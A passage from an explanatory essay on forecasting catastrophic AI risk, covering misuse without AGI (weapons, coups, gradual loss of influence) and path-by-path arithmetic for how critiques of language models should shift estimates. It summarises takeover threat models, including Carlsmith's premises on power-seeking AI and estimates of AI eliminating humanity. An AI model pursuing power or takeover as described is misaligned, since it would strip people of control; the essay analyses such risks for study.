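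Anthropic considers the catastrophic risk at the CB-1 level "low, but still not negligible" with its safeguards in place. The ability matters only if somebody wants to kill on that scale, avoids detection and produces a weapon that works. The weapon would also have to overcome vaccines, quarantines and other defences, which AI may improve too. Even a pandemic that killed millions would leave most people alive and humanity in control.

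Still, small increases can combine into a larger one. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and led twice as many people to try, the expected number of successful attacks would be 2.8 times as high. Tests of a model don't measure how many people would attempt an attack without it, so the expected number might still be very small.

### Concentration of power

Rulers depend on people such as soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that did their work would weaken this limit on rulers' power, and a small group might use it to take permanent control.

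Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coup needs 50 key people to cooperate, and that each is 90% likely to do so. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 cooperate is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If AI replaces 40 of them, the chance rises to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Real people influence one another, so the figures mean little, but a plot that needs fewer people has fewer who could stop it by refusing.

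This route requires AI to replace only a small share of workers, as long as they are the right ones. Language models can already sort through large numbers of messages, which would help a government find its opponents. Replacing soldiers and police officers is much harder, because it requires reliable machines that can use force. Until those exist, someone planning a coup needs armed people who will obey.

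A company or country could also gain power by automating research. Anthropic watches for AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself, where rapid progress might upset the global balance of power. It judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached that level, because the company saw no sustained doubling of its pace of AI progress from using AI, and the model was not close to replacing its researchers. Anthropic reported much the same about Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, in that model's *System Card* (2026).

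Propaganda might also contribute to a catastrophe. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 trained only to be helpful scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test may have become too easy and the targets were simulated people.

None of these tests measures the probability of a successful coup. Courts, rival states and divisions within the ruling group would still hinder one, and citizens could use AI to expose abuses. The danger also depends heavily on who controls the systems, which no test of a model can determine.

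### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose their influence without anyone seizing it. A company might replace its staff with AI because it is cheaper, and its competitors would have to follow. If a government came to depend on taxes from AI companies instead of workers, it would have less reason to listen to the public. Officials might rely on AI to write laws because they couldn't keep up otherwise. Each step could look sensible, but people might eventually have little say over what happens, even if they could still vote.

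This would take much more automation than a coup would. As long as some essential work requires people, they can refuse to do it, and their wages may even rise as AI makes everything else cheaper. AI would probably have to take over nearly all important work, including much physical work. By then the systems together would be close to AGI, even if no single system was.

A sceptic can add that voters and institutions would have years to respond, and that machines have replaced workers before without ending self-government. These are good reasons to expect resistance, though earlier machines left people with plenty of other essential work. No existing test shows how likely this outcome is, so any estimate rests mostly on judgement about politics and economics.

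### Add a separate term

A forecaster can include these dangers by estimating each one separately from the risk from AGI:

risk without AGI ≈ sum of (chance that the ability exists × chance that it then leads to catastrophe)

The sum is accurate enough when the individual risks are small. The following example uses invented numbers for the period to 2036.

| Danger | Chance that the ability exists | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Contribution |
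|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 95% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Known biological or chemical weapon | 80% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| New biological or chemical weapon | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Seizure of power | 40% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Gradual loss of influence | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |

The total is 2.5%. Each entry should include only catastrophes that happen without AGI, since the forecaster would otherwise count some of them twice.

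Suppose she also puts the risk from AGI by 2036 at 10%, then lowers it to 2% after reading a critique of language models. Her total falls from roughly 12% to 4.5%, and systems that fall short of AGI now account for more than half of it.

If the critic denies only that language models will become generally intelligent, none of the entries in the table needs to change. Even the last entry could stand, because many specialised systems might together do most of the work. A critique of deep learning as a route to AGI also doesn't reduce what deep networks can already do, such as Astra's successful attack on the browser.

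More specific critiques can lower particular entries. If language models will never have original ideas, as the weaknesses Anthropic found in Mythos 5.1 might suggest, that lowers the chance of a new weapon but not of a known one. Cutting the 30% to 3% would reduce the total to about 2%. If AI helps novices less in practice than on tests, the entry for known weapons would also be lower. Denying that language models have goals would change little, because people can supply them.

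Arguments about society can justify a lower estimate of the chance that an ability leads to catastrophe, and they don't depend on any view about language models. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, and better security and public health would help against several of these dangers at once.

A delay in AGI could increase this part of the estimate, because people would spend longer with powerful systems that fall short of it. A risk of 2.5% over ten years is about 0.25% a year, so ten more years at the same rate would add about 2.5 percentage points. To avoid that increase, people would have to improve their defences faster than the systems became more dangerous.

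## Calculate the risk path by path

The forecaster who read a critique of language models and cut her estimate of AGI risk from 10% to 2% may have cut it too much. Other methods might produce AGI instead, so some of the probability she took from language models should go to them. To work out how much, she has to estimate the risk separately for each development path.

### The formula

The risk of catastrophe by a horizon H is

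risk by H = P₁r₁ + P₂r₂ + P₃r₃ + … + N

P₁ is the chance that AGI first arrives by path 1, no later than H, and r₁ is the conditional risk on that path. The other pairs are defined the same way for the other paths. The P's and the chance of no AGI by H must add up to 100%. N is the chance of a catastrophe without AGI, which the totals below hold fixed and leave out. For simplicity, the formula dates a catastrophe to AGI's arrival, even if the harm comes years later.

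The word "first" keeps the paths from overlapping. In a footnote to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes says that more than one method may be able to produce transformative AI, in which case what matters is which gets there first. He assumes that language models are far enough ahead that they will either get there first or stall.

The conditional risk on a path has to include whatever the first AGI leads to. Suppose AGI comes from language models and then invents a more dangerous kind of AI. A catastrophe caused by the second system still belongs to the language-model path. If, with invented numbers, the first system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe itself and a 50% chance of leading to a successor that carries a 20% risk, the conditional risk is

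1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 14.5%

That is nearly three times the risk from the language model alone. The first system might also help make the second one safe, in which case the 20% is too high.

Some systems won't fit neatly into one path. Greenblatt expects developers to build the next method around a language model, and a forecaster who agrees can give such hybrids a separate path.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

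*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a well-known calculation of AI risk, instead multiplies the probabilities of six premises, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. It covers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would let them do.

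| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in this way and do more than about $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
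| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

This kind of chain is a good way to find out where two people disagree, but it has only one probability for each step, so a critique of language models is hard to include. The obvious place for it is the first premise. If a critic persuaded someone to lower that premise from 65% to 40%, the total would fall from 5.1% to 3.2%. The new total is correct only if the other five premises, whose probabilities multiply to 7.9%, are just as likely for the kinds of AI that remain.

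Carlsmith's comments on the third premise suggest that its probability may depend on how developers build the system. He expected full alignment to be very difficult, especially if developers keep using methods like current machine learning, where they select systems for measurable behaviour without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. Someone who expects a successor that learns purely from rewards might raise the probability of the third premise to 60%, which would raise the estimate from 7.9% to 11.9%. Someone who expects programmers to write good goals by hand might lower it to 20%, which would reduce the estimate to 4%.

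A forecaster can combine the two methods by multiplying the probabilities of the last five premises separately for each path. Each product is only part of that path's conditional risk, because Carlsmith left out catastrophes in which people misuse AI.

He also gave several reasons not to take his number too seriously, and most of them apply to a sum over paths as well:

- The product is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe can happen when one of the premises is false. Somebody might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, for example, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for this.
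- People hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so a chain with more premises tends to produce a lower total. Carlsmith checked this with a version that had only three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%, but he admitted that he had grown used to the longer one.
- Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

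Adding up the risk across paths requires even more guesses than this, so it is more useful for working out whether a critique should raise or lower the estimate than for producing the estimate.

### Published estimates rarely separate technologies

It is hard to find a published estimate that gives separate figures for AGI from language models and AGI from something else. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked each of 241 models for a single overall probability. It also asked them to choose the most likely main cause from loss of control, competitive pressure, organisational failure and malicious use, none of which specifies the kind of AI.

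Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also separate pathways by cause. They argue that multiplying capability, autonomy, access and so on into a single product would hide important differences between the pathways. They add that blocking one pathway doesn't show that the overall risk is lower until someone has examined the alternatives. The same reasoning applies to technologies, though the paper gives no numbers.

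Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of AI takeover at five levels of political will and effort by AI companies. His estimates range from 7% in the most favourable case to 75% where hardly anyone is working on the problem. If he is even roughly right, the conditional risk for a single technology could vary tenfold with how seriously people take the risk.

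Scott Alexander keeps the date of AGI apart from its danger in *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then considers the first AIs powerful enough that people could no longer stop them from eliminating humanity. With the present level of safety work, he thinks there is a 20% chance that they would want to. If they don't eliminate humanity, he sees a further 30% chance that something else permanently curtails its potential, such as a regime with abhorrent values. Together these make

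0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%

He doesn't divide the 44% between technologies. He also thinks there is an even chance that people could still stop a hostile AI ten years after AGI arrives. If so, counting catastrophes from the date of AGI overstates the risk of one happening by a near date such as 2040, but this matters less for a distant date.

Byrnes comes closest to comparing the technologies when he says he would be slightly less concerned if language models were sufficient, but he gives no number. Anyone who wants a path-by-path estimate has to supply most of the figures themselves.

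### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A forecaster divides the possible routes to AGI into language models (including those trained with a lot of reinforcement learning), other deep learning, and other methods. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if AGI comes from language models, because they pick up some human habits from text. She puts it at 20% for other deep learning, because she partly shares Byrnes's worry about systems that learn only from rewards. For other methods, she puts it at 15%. A critic then persuades her that language models will almost certainly never become AGI.

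| | Conditional risk | By 2040, before | By 2040, after | By 2100, before | By 2100, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 10% | 50% | 5% | 55% | 5% |
| Other deep learning | 20% | 15% | 25% | 30% | 65% |
| Other methods | 15% | 5% | 8% | 10% | 20% |
| No AGI by then | – | 30% | 62% | 5% | 10% |
| **Risk of catastrophe** | | **8.75%** | **6.7%** | **13%** | **16.5%** |

For example, her original risk by 2040 is

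50% × 10% + 15% × 20% + 5% × 15% = 8.75%

The critique lowers her risk estimate for 2040 and raises it for 2100. For 2040, she moves 45 percentage points away from language models, 13 to other methods and 32 to "no AGI by then". For 2100, she moves 50 points away from language models, and 45 of them go to other methods because she thinks there is plenty of time for one of them to succeed. She rates those methods as more dangerous, so the total risk goes up.

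Her estimate of the total risk by 2040 falls because the critique has made her think AGI is much less likely by then. It has also made her think AGI would be rather more dangerous if it did arrive. Dividing the total risk by the chance of AGI gives the risk if AGI arrives by 2040, which rises from 12.5% (8.75 ÷ 70) to 17.6% (6.7 ÷ 38).

The result depends on her view that successors are more dangerous. If she gave every path a conditional risk of 15%, the critique would lower the total risk from 10.5% to 5.7% by 2040 and from 14.25% to 13.5% by 2100. The fall by 2100 is less than one percentage point, which offers little reassurance given that the critique nearly ruled out her leading candidate.

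### The test for a lower estimate

A forecaster can work out which way her estimate should move without filling in the whole table. Let m be the probability that a critique takes away from language models, and let s be the fraction of it that goes to successors within the horizon. Let r(L) be the conditional risk for language models and r(S) the average conditional risk for the successors, weighted by how much of the probability each one receives. The critique removes a risk of m × r(L) and adds a risk of m × s × r(S), so the total changes by

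m × (s × r(S) − r(L))

The total therefore falls only if

s × r(S) < r(L)

In the example, s is 13/45, or 0.29, by 2040, and the successors' average risk is about 18.8%. Their product is 5.4%, which is below the 10% for language models, so the total falls. By 2100, s is 45/50, or 0.9, and the average risk is 18.9%. The product is then 17%, which is above 10%, so the total rises.

A more persuasive critique of language models takes more probability away from them, which increases m. A larger m makes the change in risk larger, but it can't turn an increase into a decrease. Evidence that language models have reached a dead end therefore doesn't show whether a dead end would lower the risk.

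The critique lowers the estimate only if s is below r(L)/r(S). If successors are half as dangerous as language models, this ratio is 2, and s can't exceed 1, so the critique always lowers the estimate. If they are twice as dangerous, s has to be below 0.5. If we keep 10% for language models but use Byrnes's 90% for the successor, s has to be below 0.11.

In the worked example, the limit is 0.53. If s rose linearly from 0.29 in 2040 to 0.9 in 2100, it would pass the limit in about 2064. A forecaster with these beliefs would therefore probably call the critique reassuring if asked about 2050 and alarming if asked about 2070, Carlsmith's horizon.

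#### What is a reasonable value for s?

The forecaster had no particular basis for her 0.29 for 2040, and Alexander's rule of thumb in Astral Codex Ten gives a higher number. Suppose AGI needs one more advance as big as the transformer, and that advance takes two years to develop after its invention. That leaves 12 of the 14 years to 2040 to invent it, and the rule gives a chance of 12/(9 + 12), or 57%. This is just above her limit of 0.53, so her estimate for 2040 would rise slightly after the critique, from 8.75% to about 9.1%. If AGI needs two such advances, s drops to 0.57², or about 33%, and her estimate falls to about 7%.

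Whether the critique is reassuring even for 2040 may therefore depend on whether one or two breakthroughs are missing. The critics have said little about how many are missing, and the rule is too crude to settle such a close question.

Some people who doubt language models would choose a much higher s. The forum post *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) says that transformers won't reach transformative AI, but that it is still likely to arrive in two to ten years because language models will speed up the search for something better. On that view, s for 2040 is close to 1. If the forecaster agreed, the critique would raise her estimate for 2040 to about 12.7%.

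### A safer successor, or a broader critique

Suppose the critic also convinces her that the deep-learning successor will be easy to control, and she lowers its conditional risk from 20% to 5%. With the shares for 2100 after the critique, her total is

5% × 10% + 65% × 5% + 20% × 15% = 6.75%

This is about half the original 13%, but most of the drop comes from the argument about safety. If she had always believed that other deep learning carried a 5% risk, she would have started at 8.5%, and doubts about language models would have lowered that only to 6.75%. LeCun, for example, makes both arguments together.

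The order of the two arguments also affects how much each one seems to matter. If she hears the critique first, her estimate rises from 13% to 16.5%, and the safety argument then lowers it by almost ten points. The final figure is the same either way, so checking the 5% is more useful than arguing over how much each argument contributed.

Now suppose that she accepts a critique of deep learning as a whole. By 2100, she gives language models 2%, other deep learning 8% and other methods 50%, with a 40% chance of no AGI. Her total is

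2% × 10% + 8% × 20% + 50% × 15% = 9.3%

This is well below 13%, although the critique doesn't address whether the other methods are safe. The test also works here if we treat the abandoned paths as one. Language models and other deep learning lose a total of 75 points, which had an average risk of 12.9%. Other methods gain 40 points, so s is 0.53, and 0.53 × 15% is 8%. The estimate falls because so much of the probability moves past 2100. If all of the extra 35 points of "no AGI by then" eventually went to other methods, the total risk over a longer horizon would rise to about 14.6%.

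If the methods that replace deep learning are more dangerous, the risk may not fall. If other methods carry a 25% risk, the total by 2100 is 14.3%. She should compare this with 14%, the total her original shares give with the same 25%, rather than with the 13% she began with. On these figures, proof that deep learning had failed would barely change the risk by 2100.

### Combine the critique with the successor forecast

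The table shows which way a critique should move the estimate. It groups those of the six levels of critique that lead to the same verdict. "In time" means before the horizon.

| What the critique rules out | Successor mostly arrives in time and is much safer | Successor mostly arrives in time and is more dangerous | Much of the probability moves past the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger versions of today's models | Lower, because the improved model is safer. The delay adds little. | Higher, because almost all the probability moves to a riskier system. | Lower by that date, but a critique this narrow gives little reason to expect a long wait. |
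| All language models | Lower, because safer successors take over most of the probability (8.5% to 6.75% by 2100). | Higher, because the added danger outweighs a short delay (13% to 16.5% by 2100). | Lower by that date, because few successors arrive in time (8.75% to 6.7% by 2040). |
| All deep learning | Lower, because a safer method replaces both language models and other deep networks. | Higher only if the new method is dangerous enough to outweigh a longer wait (14% to 14.3% by 2100). | Lower by that date, because more paths are delayed (13% to 9.3% by 2100). |
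| Every program that learns | Lower, if people can write an AGI by hand and specify a safe goal. | Higher, if they can write one but leave something important out of its goal. | Lower by that date, and probably by the most, because hardly any methods remain. |

A critic who gives no successor forecast has no column, so the forecaster has to use her own expectations for the missing figures.

A critic can also belong in different columns for different dates. Marcus's estimate of at least ten years puts him in the last column for 2030 but doesn't determine his column for 2100.

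### Common errors and which way they push

#### Deleting a path and leaving its probability nowhere

The most natural mistake is to lower the share for language models without raising any other share. In the worked example for 2100, this means cutting language models from 55% to 5% while leaving other deep learning at 30% and other methods at 10%. The total risk then comes to 8%, less than half of the correct 16.5%. This mistake always makes the estimate too low, unless no successor arrives within the horizon. It is easy to spot because the shares no longer add up to 100%. Here they add up to 50%, which leaves half of the possible futures unaccounted for.

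People who want to keep their estimate high can make the opposite mistake of giving all of the lost probability to the remaining paths, as if there would be no delay. For 2040, spreading the 45 points over the successors in their original proportions gives an estimate of about 12.7% instead of the correct 6.7%. This mistake is harder to see because the shares do add up.

#### Comparing different horizons

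If the forecaster compares her old estimate for 2100 with her new one for 2040, the critique seems to cut the risk in half, from 13% to 6.7%. If she compares her old estimate for 2040 with her new one for 2100, the risk seems to nearly double. Mixing dates this way is particularly easy with other people's figures. Carlsmith's 5% applies to 2070, Hubinger's ">10%" applies to a decade, and Byrnes's 90% has no date.

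Estimates of "p(doom)" also cover different outcomes. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

#### Counting the delay twice

In the worked example, the critique reduces the chance of AGI by 2040 from 70% to 38%, and the total of 6.7% already includes that reduction. A forecaster who lowered the total again because AGI is now further away would count the reduction twice. Scaling it by 38/70, for example, would give 3.6%, which is too low.

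A less obvious version of this mistake is to lower the successors' conditional risks because the successors are "a long way off". A conditional risk already assumes that AGI has arrived, so a longer wait isn't by itself a reason to lower it, though better preparation would be.

#### Using the language-model risk for every path

Someone can move the probability correctly and still judge the risk of every path by what they know about chatbots. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes complains that some safety researchers, when asked, put half or more of their probability on AI quite unlike language models, but talk and act as if language models were certain to get there first. He allows that they may have a good reason, since the language-model scenario is more urgent and easier to work on. But treating that scenario as certain is a poor way to estimate risk. If the forecaster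 used a 10% risk for every path, her total for 2100 after the critique would be 9% instead of 16.5%. If the successors were safer than language models, the same habit would make her estimate too high.

#### Keeping conditional risks fixed when the date changes

The worked example also makes this mistake, because it gives each path the same conditional risk whether AGI arrives in 2035 or 2095. If people use the extra time well, the example overstates the risk that remains after the critique. Alexander thinks a very good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work would lower the chance of doom by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre team rushed by its company. That is twice the example's gap in risk between language models and other deep learning.

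A much smaller improvement would cancel the increase for 2100. The successors contribute 16 of the 16.5 points, so the total would return to 13% if the delay reduced their conditional risks by about 22%. That would take about five years if each year of research removes 5% of the remaining risk, as before, or about ten years if research is only half as effective for the new kind of system.

The error can also hide an increase. If the delay leads to spare computing power, more developers and less warning, the risk from other deep learning might be 25% when it arrives, and the total for 2100 would be about 19.8%. A forecaster who isn't sure which of these effects is stronger can calculate the total both ways and report the range.
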